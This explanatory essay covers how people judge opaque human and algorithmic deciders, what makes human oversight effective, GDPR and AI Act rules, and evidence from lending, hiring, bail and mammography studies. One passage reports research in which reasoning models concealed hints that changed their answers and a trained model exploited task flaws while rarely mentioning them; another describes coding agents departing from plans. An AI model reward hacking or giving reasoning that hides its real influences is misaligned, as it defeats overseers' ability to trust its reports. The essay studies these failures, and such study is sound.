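People worry more about opaque machines than about opaque people. *The Human Black-Box*, by Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, suggests that this is because people think they understand human deciders better than they really do. In three experiments with about 400 online participants each, people rated how well they understood the way a judge, a recruiter or a radiologist made a decision, or the way an algorithm made the same decision. Half of the participants had to explain the process in detail before giving their rating. The table shows the average ratings, from 1 (no understanding)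 to 7 (complete understanding).

| Decision | Human | Algorithm | Human, after trying to explain | Algorithm, after trying to explain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judging the risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Assessing video interviews | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosing disease from MRI scans | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Trying to explain how recruiters and algorithms make decisions left participants less confident that they understood either, and their confidence fell much more for recruiters. This closed most of the gap between the two, but participants still rated their understanding of recruiters 0.8 points higher. These ratings measure how well participants felt they understood, so they don't show whether participants actually understood recruiters any better.

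Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would make the decision and assume that another person makes it the same way. In a further experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people could easily judge the risk of reoffending, and others that this was very difficult. Among those told it was easy, trying to explain lowered the ratings by 1.38 points for a judge and 0.72 for an algorithm. Among those told it was difficult, the drop for the judge was only 0.48. Asking people to list how they differed from a radiologist also reduced the illusion.

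Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed 179 people ten loan applicants, with predictions of whether each would repay. They attributed the same predictions to a credit analyst for some participants and to a statistical model for others. Four predictions were wrong, all about applicants who did repay. These four applicants were two men and two women in one version, and all women in the other.

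At the end, participants who thought a model had made the predictions rated them as less fair than those who thought an analyst had, by about a third of a standard deviation, and as harder to understand, by about four-tenths. Both groups had seen the same information. The difference in understanding is less certain than the difference in fairness, because it wasn't statistically significant in the ratings participants gave after each applicant. The groups gave similar ratings until they saw the first mistake. Their ratings then diverged, mainly when all the mistakes affected women, and participants rated the biased analyst about as highly as the unbiased model.

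Some of the demand for transparency therefore seems to come from the label "algorithm" rather than a lack of information. The demand may still be reasonable. People might expect a biased model to treat every woman the same way, and a biased analyst to be less consistent. In this experiment the analyst was exactly as consistent as the model, but participants had only ten cases in which to notice this.

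### When a machine can give reasons in words

Language models have removed one of the practical differences that Doshi-Velez and Kortz described. A model can read a loan application, recommend a refusal, and then answer unexpected questions about that recommendation in ordinary prose. It can mention beliefs and aims as naturally as Mary does when she explains why she stayed in. Its answers have the form that Zerilli and colleagues asked for, but they may not describe what produced the recommendation.

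Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by planting a hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, probably because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The researchers also trained a model in six settings where it could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw in the task. The model learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the settings its reasoning mentioned the flaw in fewer than 2% of cases.

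*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that used no planted hints. Models were asked whether one thing was larger than another and, separately, whether the second was larger than the first. Some models tended to say yes to both questions, or no to both, and wrote a plausible justification each time. This happened with 13% of the pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first. A model can answer consistently and still leave out what influenced it, so the lower figure doesn't mean that nearly all of Claude's stated reasons were true.

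The closest parallel to the human experiments is an arithmetic example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. Nisbett and Wilson's participants also gave explanations that sounded like the usual way of doing things.

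The 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet can't be compared directly with the 3 people in 12 who mentioned the pill, because the figures measure different things. Nisbett and Schachter could only compare groups, so they didn't know which of the 12 the pill had influenced. If it had influenced only six, the three who mentioned it would be half of those affected. Researchers can ask a language model the same question with and without the hint, so they have a much better idea of which answers the hint changed. The hints were also written in the question, where the model could easily have quoted them, while the shoppers had no reason to think about the position of the stockings.

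People in these experiments gave their reasons after they had acted, whereas a reasoning model writes much of its reasoning before it answers and may need those written steps to solve a hard problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that when a hint was so complicated that models had to work through it in writing, their reasoning almost always showed that they had used it. A hint that simply gives away the answer needs no such work, so a model can use it without mentioning it. A prejudice against certain postcodes would probably be closer to the simple hint.

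These results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and the rates differ so much between models and kinds of hint that a lender couldn't assume any of them applied to its own system. But it could run a similar test by changing only the postcode on a few thousand old applications, then measuring how often the recommendation changed and, when it did, how often the stated reasons mentioned the postcode. It couldn't test a loan officer this way, because she would soon notice the repeated applications.

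## What counts as a human in the loop

A lender can have an employee review its software's recommendations even if it can't tell whether the software gives true reasons for them. The employee counts as a human in the loop even if they click "approve" without reading anything. *Effective oversight* requires a person who has the power, information, time and motive to correct the system, and who does so often enough to matter.

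Imagine three reviewers at the lender whose jobs look the same on an organisation chart. Ana approves an application every 12 seconds. Ben sees the software's score and recommendation but not the application. Carol has the whole file and as much time as she needs, but she loses part of her bonus whenever she disagrees with the software.

### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this reliably only under four conditions:

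- *Causal power*: she can change the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives her only a "pseudo-option", and so does a procedure in which nobody considers what she says.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would do.
- *Self-control*: she can choose a course of action and carry it through, which includes keeping her attention on the task. Watching a fleet of driverless vehicles may be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
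- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk.

The table applies these conditions to the lender's reviewers.

| Condition | Ana (12 seconds a case) | Ben (sees only the score) | Carol (loses money by disagreeing) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal power | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Epistemic access | Only for obvious errors | No | Yes |
| Self-control | Not for long | Yes | Debatable |
| Fitting intentions | Yes | Yes | Weakened |

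Ben can overrule the software but has no way of knowing when he should. Suppose the software is right about 90% of applicants and Ben, wanting to look diligent, overrules one recommendation in ten at random. The share of correct decisions falls to 82%, because most of the recommendations he overrules were right.

Ana may be good enough for a narrow task. Twelve seconds is long enough to notice that someone has typed an income of £3 million, but not to find out that a missed payment belongs to another customer.

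Carol's case is harder to classify. Sterz and colleagues say that a reviewer must be free in her actions "in a relevant sense", and it is debatable whether the threat of a smaller bonus removes that freedom. One could also say that the bonus has given her the wrong intentions. Either way, the lender caused the problem and would have to change the bonus to fix it.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions are together enough to make someone morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. Ben therefore isn't responsible for errors he couldn't have seen, even if he signed the decision. People in that position seem to feel this way too. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between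 themselves and the crash.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood or severity of harm. They also put more weight on the organisation, which must explicitly assign the job to someone, train that person and give them enough time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that the work should be stimulating and allow some autonomy, which would help the reviewer stay attentive and motivated.

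The framework describes three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective. In *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In *error detection*, she finds bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In *synergy*, she overrides bad outputs and leaves good ones alone, well enough that she and the system together do better than either would alone. A reviewer can manage error detection without synergy. If the system is right 90% of the time, and she fixes half of its mistakes but also overturns a tenth of its correct answers, the final decisions are right only 86% of the time. A rule that calls for "effective" oversight therefore ought to specify which of the three it requires.

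Gaube and colleagues also argue that people reviewing single cases can't provide all the oversight a system needs. Developers need to look at many results together, for instance to see whether the system is getting worse over time, and compliance officers need the power to demand changes. Carol might see nothing unusual in one refusal that counts parental leave as unemployment, but someone looking at a few hundred of them together would easily notice the problem.

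### One reviewer, several jobs

Catching errors is only one reason to have a human reviewer. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles, including correcting the system, justifying its decisions, protecting people's dignity, taking responsibility and slowing the process down. A lender might want the same employee to catch errors, supply context that the software lacks, take responsibility and reassure the public, but these jobs need different working arrangements.

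Suppose a lender has one reviewer and receives 2,400 applications in an eight-hour day. If it wants to tell every applicant that a person has looked at her case, the reviewer has 12 seconds for each. If it mainly wants to catch errors, it would probably do better to have the reviewer spend ten minutes on each of the 48 most doubtful cases, but then nobody would look at the other 2,352. The choice of cases also limits which errors the reviewer can catch. *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (Clyde, 2021) gives the example of social media moderators, who see only the posts that software has selected. They can clear an innocent post that the software flagged but can't catch a harmful one that it missed.

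Supplying context can conflict with catching errors. To catch errors, a reviewer should probably judge the file before seeing the score, so that the score doesn't influence her. But to supply context, she needs to know what the software has already taken into account, or she may count it twice. She also needs permission to make exceptions, such as for an applicant who missed a payment because of a hospital stay. A lender that rates reviewers by how closely they follow its usual rules will record that exception as a mistake.

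Making one named person responsible for each decision can discourage them from overruling the software. If Carol's manager blames her when she approves an applicant against the software's advice and the applicant defaults, but blames nobody when the software approved the applicant, she is safest agreeing with the software. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but unable to do so.

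Reassurance is the easiest of these jobs to do badly, because a reviewer can reassure people without doing anything useful. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, since companies and commentators often use it to make a system sound safe without saying what the person does. They suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is of that effect.

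### The MABA-MABA trap

Engineers have long divided work between people and machines by listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at", or MABA-MABA for short. Crootof and colleagues use the name for a trap that policymakers fall into when they worry about something an algorithm can't do and respond by adding a human who can. The policymakers expect the combination to have both the software's consistency and the human's ability to handle unusual cases.

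People and software may perform differently together than they did alone. A loan officer who was good at judging unusual applicants may have learned this by interviewing hundreds of ordinary ones. If the software now handles those, she gets less practice, and she sees its recommendation before she has formed her own view. Decisions also become less consistent than the software's alone, because they depend on which officer receives the file. The lender could end up with less skilled judgment and less consistency than it expected.

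Crootof and colleagues don't take a position on which decisions people or machines should make. They advise regulating the combined system of people and machines, as governments already do with railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. For the lender, this would mean rules about caseloads, screen design and training, as well as a rule that an officer must sign.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

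*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Others require more human involvement. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions that involve facial recognition.

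Green objects that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make bad systems look acceptable. An agency that might have had to abandon an error-prone algorithm can keep it by adding a reviewer, and when something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame that reviewer. On this view, a rule that requires ineffective oversight can be worse than no rule, because it reduces the pressure to fix the algorithm or stop using it.

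Green proposes that an agency should first justify in writing why it wants to use an algorithm for a high-stakes decision. It would have to give evidence that the planned form of oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The public would then review the document, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval. If an algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, adding a person wouldn't make it acceptable.

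The evidence against reviewers is less one-sided than Green suggests in his first objection. Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed and cite cases in which operators found a system's errors. But the proposal doesn't depend on reviewers always failing. It puts the burden of proof on the agency, which is reasonable because the agency can run the test. The agency could add some wrong and some correct recommendations to Ana's queue and count how many of each she overturned. It would have to do this without telling her when, since she would probably be more careful if she knew.

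Under the proposal, an agency might also have to wait for approval to use software that does better than its unaided staff, even though the staff never had to provide this kind of evidence about themselves.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

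The word "solely" in Article 22 gives organisations a reason to add a human who does very little. Clyde argues that companies can avoid the article by setting up a review department instead of considering whether they should use the technology at all. If Ben's signature were enough to count as human involvement, the lender's applicants would lose the protection without getting any real review.

The Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA could argue that the bank had made the decision, and the bank could argue that its decision wasn't solely automated.

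As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, SCHUFA's scores were plainly automated, so the dispute was mainly about whether a score is a decision. The court held that a score counts as a decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. In this case, a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that treating the score as mere preparation would let companies circumvent Article 22.

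*Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, points out that the court also read the article as a general prohibition. A company therefore has to comply even if nobody has objected.

This is a better test than asking whether a human was present, because it depends on what happens to people with poor scores. However, the court didn't say how often a bank must follow a score to count as drawing on it strongly. The case also involved a score from an outside company, so it doesn't directly settle what happens when a lender's employee routinely approves what the lender's own software recommends, though the worry about circumvention seems to apply there too. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, since careful reviewers would also agree most of the time with software that was usually right.

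The European Commission has proposed that Article 22 of the GDPR no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital rights group EDRi (2026). In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped this change. The change was not in force in April 2026, when the Council of the EU was still discussing a second compromise text on the GDPR. The omnibus law that the EU adopted in July 2026 amends the AI Act but not the GDPR.

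Britain has already changed its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations automate most significant decisions if they provide safeguards, including a way to obtain human intervention. Its rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", so Ben's signature probably wouldn't avoid these rules.

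### Article 14 of the AI Act

While Article 22 restricts decisions made without a human, Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), the people who oversee a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
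- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

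The list largely overlaps with the first two conditions of Sterz and colleagues. Ben would fail it, because he can't interpret a score properly without the file. It's less clear whether Ana and Carol would fail. Another part of the Act requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, which could be read as ruling out 12-second reviews or a penalty for disagreeing. But Article 14 sets no limit on caseloads and doesn't require evidence that reviewers correct errors. A reviewer can also be aware of automation bias and still give in to it. Green's proposal would require evidence that reviewers correct errors, at least from public agencies.

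These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They would have applied to many high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. *AI Act*, a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The first standard for high-risk systems was published only in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

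A system already on sale when the duties begin, such as one for credit scoring, is exempt until its design changes significantly, and its maker can keep selling copies in the meantime. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

### Approving an agent's actions

Most of these rules assume that a reviewer considers one decision at a time. AI agents carry out a task in many steps. They can edit files, run programs and make payments in quick succession, and they often ask the user for permission as they go. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention. The user is in a position much like Ana's, except that the user also wants the task finished.

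Mitchell and colleagues report research in which even experienced software developers took shortcuts when overseeing coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Both shortcuts save time and usually work, but an agent can depart from its plan, and tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for.

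Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important points, rotating overseers and training people to recognise fatigue. For instance, an agent could edit a copy of a project freely and ask for approval only before making a payment or deleting something it couldn't restore. The user would have fewer requests and more time for each. But someone would have to decide in advance which actions were important, and several steps that look harmless on their own can do damage together.

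## When human review makes decisions better or worse

A reviewer with the power to correct software can also overrule it when it is right. Suppose a decision has only two possible answers, such as approving or refusing a loan, and the two kinds of error are equally bad. The software is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer reverses a share *c* of its errors and a share *f* of its correct answers. Her review improves the decisions only if

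*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

The left side counts the errors she fixes, and the right side counts the ones she adds. If the software is wrong about 10% of applicants, and she reverses 40% of its errors and 5% of its correct answers, then in 1,000 cases she fixes 40 mistakes and makes 45 new ones. She shows some skill, since she is eight times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one, but there are nine times as many right answers to reverse. Her review improves accuracy only if more than half of her overrides are right, and here only 40 of 85 are.

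The table keeps *c* at 40% and shows how careful she must be as the software improves.

| Software's error rate | Errors she fixes per 1,000 cases | Review helps only if *f* is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 80 | 10% |
| 10% | 40 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 20 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 4 | 0.4% |

The table probably overstates how well she would do. The errors that remain in better software are likely to be in cases that people also find hard, so *c* would probably fall too.

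Over-reliance on software means a low *c*, and under-reliance means a high *f*. Only under-reliance can make the final decisions worse than the software's own. A reviewer who accepts everything costs money and adds nothing, but she doesn't add errors either. (She may still do worse than she would have done without the software, if it talks her out of correct answers.)

If one kind of error is worse than the other, the reviewer can be right less than half the time and still be useful. If a missed cancer is judged 50 times as bad as a false alarm, a screening programme should accept up to 50 false alarms for each extra cancer a radiologist finds.

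Human review is also more likely to improve decisions when the reviewer knows something relevant that the software doesn't. Suppose a loan officer has a hospital's letter explaining why an applicant missed some payments. The software's average error rate is a poor guide to this case, because most applicants have no such letter. If the software wrongly refuses seven in ten applicants who have one, reversing all its refusals in that group will correct more mistakes than it creates, however accurate the software is about everyone else. The benefit depends on how often the software is wrong in the cases the officer overrides. An applicant's apparent nervousness may also be unknown to the software, but it isn't relevant information and doesn't justify an override.

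### People and AI in experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured how people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, people or AI. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

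The result depended mostly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Tasks in which people chose between fixed options showed losses, while tasks in which they created something, such as a text or an image, showed a small gain that could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

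Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Since *e* was 27% in both tasks, the difference must have come from *c* and *f*. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. That seems plausible, although the experiments didn't test it directly.

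In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI. They had AI agents find and read the studies, and checked small samples of the agents' work themselves. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better (by 0.53) than people alone, but worse (by 0.35) than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone. The second figure is less certain because most experimenters hadn't tested the AI by itself, so it comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons.

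Studies in medicine often sound more positive. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 140 of them and reports that most found benefits from human-AI teams. This needn't contradict the meta-analyses, because a team can beat clinicians working alone and still do worse than the software alone. Where the law or a hospital's rules require a doctor to decide, the comparison with doctors alone is the useful one, but it can't show that the doctor is making the software's decisions safer.

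### Recruiters who overruled a better tool

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to pick applicants who were good at mathematics. Each recruiter judged 44 applications, the first 12 for practice. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each person's real score. Some recruiters worked alone, while others received recommendations from one of three tools and knew roughly how accurate their tool was. The table gives approximate regression results.

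| Tool | Accuracy of the tool alone | How often recruiters followed it | Recruiters' final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | | 72.3% |
| Weaker | 75% | 53% | 75.4% |
| Stronger | 85% | 74% | 74.4% |
| Perfect | 100% | 85% | 84.8% |

This experiment is weak evidence that better software makes its users worse, though people often cite it as proof. The recruiters with the stronger tool were one percentage point less accurate than those with the weaker one, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). The gap was borderline significant on a second measure that also took the recruiters' confidence into account (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

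The evidence for an effect on attention is stronger. Recruiters with no tool spent 20 seconds on each application, and those with the weaker tool spent about 30. Recruiters with the stronger tool took about as long as those with no tool, so they were "asleep" only compared with those who had the weaker one.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same figures. If the recruiters with the stronger tool had accepted every recommendation, they would have been right 85% of the time, but their overrides lowered this to about 74%. They overruled 26 of every 100 recommendations, and a rough estimate from the figures in the table is that they were right about 8 times and wrong about 18 times. They therefore caught about half of the tool's mistakes and reversed about a fifth of its correct answers. These estimates shouldn't carry much weight, because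 the same calculation implies that recruiters with the weaker tool caught 95% of its mistakes, which is hard to believe. The recruiters with the perfect tool overruled it 15% of the time, and were wrong every time.

Collins also points out that the two imperfect tools came with different descriptions. One had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". The wording may have affected the recruiters more than the tools' accuracy did. If so, an employer could keep the better software and describe it more modestly.

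### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

Radiologists reading X-rays ought to have more to add than the recruiters, who had little to add when judging mathematical ability from unfamiliar applications. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. They saw some of the images alone, and others with the software's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced specialists.

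The software was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their estimates closer to the software's, but didn't become more accurate on average. Seeing patients' clinical histories reduced their average error by 4%. The software didn't have those histories, so the radiologists had useful information of their own.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the software's evidence only about a quarter of its full weight. They also treated it as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. Suppose 10% of X-rays like this one show a certain condition, and a radiologist who notices a faint shadow puts the chance at 30%. The software's estimate is also 30%. If the two estimates were based on separate evidence, she should raise hers above 30%. But the software may only have picked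 up the same shadow, in which case she has learned almost nothing and should keep her estimate at 30%.

The first mistake alone would only have made the software less useful, but the second can make a radiologist perform worse than she did without it. Seeing the predictions helped when the software rated a condition as very unlikely and hurt when its prediction was uncertain, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Even where the predictions helped, the software alone did better than the radiologist who had seen them.

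The software in this experiment was released in 2019 and analyzed only the image. If a newer system also used the clinical history, radiologists would have less information that the system lacked, and the case for involving them would be weaker.

### Judges who depart from risk scores

Judges' overrides are harder to evaluate, because nobody finds out what a defendant in jail would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) dealt with this by comparing American bail judges who had received similar cases more or less at random but released different shares of defendants. They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% did better, and seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking events.

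Averaging the results across judges would have hidden the successful ones. A court could let those judges override the score more freely than their colleagues. But it would need many cases to identify them reliably, and defendants might reasonably object that their chance of an override depended on which judge they got.

Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia, where judges began receiving risk scores when sentencing people for non-violent felonies. The judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that the judges were lenient with young defendants, who are especially likely to reoffend. This leniency was a mistake if the only aim is to prevent crime, but judges have long regarded the young as less blameworthy, and a risk score doesn't measure blame. The override condition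 assumes agreement about what counts as an error, but people disagree about that in sentencing.

Employers may also want more from a reviewer than accurate predictions. For 58,765 vacancies, Kaya and Bogers compared how likely men and women in the Danish job portal's database were to be recommended by the software and to hear from recruiters. Women were 70% as likely as men to be among the software's top recommendations. They were 81% as likely to hear from recruiters who ignored the recommendations, and 85% as likely to hear from recruiters who checked the recommendations first.

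The best figure was due to the recruiters' own searches, not their review of the software's list. Among the candidates they picked from that list, the ratio was 79%, slightly lower than for recruiters working alone. Among those they found in their own searches afterwards, it was 88%. The recruiters also chose when to look at the recommendations, so the vacancies for which they did so may have differed from the others in other ways. The study didn't measure whether the people they contacted were suitable for the job.

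### Breast screening with a radiologist on every scan

The best evidence on patient outcomes comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden. In one group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, software scored each scan for risk, sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the score, and marked suspicious areas for them.

The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. A programme that misses more cancers will have more of them. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The researchers set out to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher with the software, and they narrowly succeeded, since the plausible range ran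 from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial doesn't show that the software reduced interval cancers, because a difference of this size could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.41).

Breast cancer screening improved when radiologists used AI. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% with and without AI. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the software reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%, and screening found 29% more cancers.

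These figures imply that screening found about 76 more cancers in the software group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Some of the remaining 65 or so might have surfaced later, when they were harder to treat. Others might never have caused symptoms, in which case finding them did the women no good. Two years of follow-up is too short to distinguish these possibilities.

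The MASAI trial is strong evidence that software can take over much of the second radiologist's work. It is weaker evidence on whether radiologists improve on the software, because no group's mammograms were read by the software alone.

PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women, was larger but not randomised (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists read every scan, and each could choose, scan by scan, whether to use software made by the Berlin company Vara. The software tagged some scans as normal. It also showed an alert if a radiologist was about to clear a scan the software had rated highly suspicious.

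Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the software group and 5.7 in the other group, with slightly fewer recalls for further tests (37.4 against 38.3). These figures are adjusted for which scans the radiologists chose to read with the software. Before the adjustment, the detection gap was smaller (6.4 against 6.0) and recalls were higher with the software (44.5 against 38.4). The researchers checked the result in several ways and it held up, but a randomised trial wouldn't have needed the adjustment. MedTech Dive notes that Vara paid for the study, and Vara's chief technology officer is one of the authors.

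PRAIM is unusual in showing overrides in both directions. The alerts led radiologists to recall 541 women whom they might otherwise have cleared, and 204 of them had cancer, or fewer than two false alarms for each cancer. The radiologists also recalled 1,905 women whose scans the software had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer, or about 94 false alarms for each cancer. The study as a whole had about six false alarms for each cancer. A programme could still let radiologists overrule the software's "normal" tag, but it should first decide whether finding one cancer justifies 94 false alarms.

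Radiologists may also have relied too much on the "normal" tags. Those who couldn't see the tags found 25 cancers among 107,164 of these scans (23 per 100,000), while the group in which at least one radiologist could see them found 20 among 154,891 (13 per 100,000). The numbers are small and the groups weren't random, so this may be chance. But radiologists also spent less time on scans with the tag, typically 16 seconds compared with 30 for scans that had neither a tag nor an alert.

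### Clearing scans without a radiologist

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal, which were 57% of the total. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the group without the software, and recalls would have been 15% lower. These results are hypothetical because radiologists did read all of those scans.

A study in Córdoba, Spain, tested AI-assisted breast screening on 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. Software from ScreenPoint Medical classified their scans by risk. Low-risk scans counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% compared with ordinary double reading. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers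 per 1,000 women, and the share of women recalled for further tests rose from 4.8% to 5.5%.

That is about seven more recalls and one more cancer found per 1,000 women, so roughly six extra false alarms, which is fairly normal for screening. Detection improved with ordinary mammograms but didn't change with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image from several X-rays.

In September 2026 Vara received the first European certificate for software that reports some breast screening scans without a radiologist. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, the software may do this only for clearly normal scans, and at least one radiologist must read every other scan. The certificate covers organised screening but not women with symptoms, and each country's guidelines determine whether its programme can use the software.

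Vara bases its case largely on PRAIM, but PRAIM didn't test the use that the certificate allows. Two radiologists read every scan in the study, including those tagged as normal. Under the certificate, nobody has to read the scans tagged as normal, and one radiologist may be enough for the rest. PRAIM's calculation addresses leaving the normal scans unread, but not having only one radiologist read the others. PRAIM also couldn't show how radiologists would behave if they knew that the easy scans had already been removed and that a higher share of the remaining ones contained cancer. The Córdoba study is closer to the certified use, but it tested a competitor's software.

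Vara also points to its monitoring system, which tracks each site's equipment, detection rate and recall rate, and returns the site to full reading by radiologists if the figures go outside set limits. Such monitoring is useful, since Google's mammography system needed a new threshold when researchers installed it at NHS sites. But monitoring can't quickly detect a small rise in missed cancers. On PRAIM's figures, a radiologist who reread 5,000 randomly chosen "normal" scans would expect to find about one cancer. To learn whether the software is missing more cancers than it should, a programme has to wait for the interval cancers, as MASAI did.

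### Dividing cases instead of checking them all

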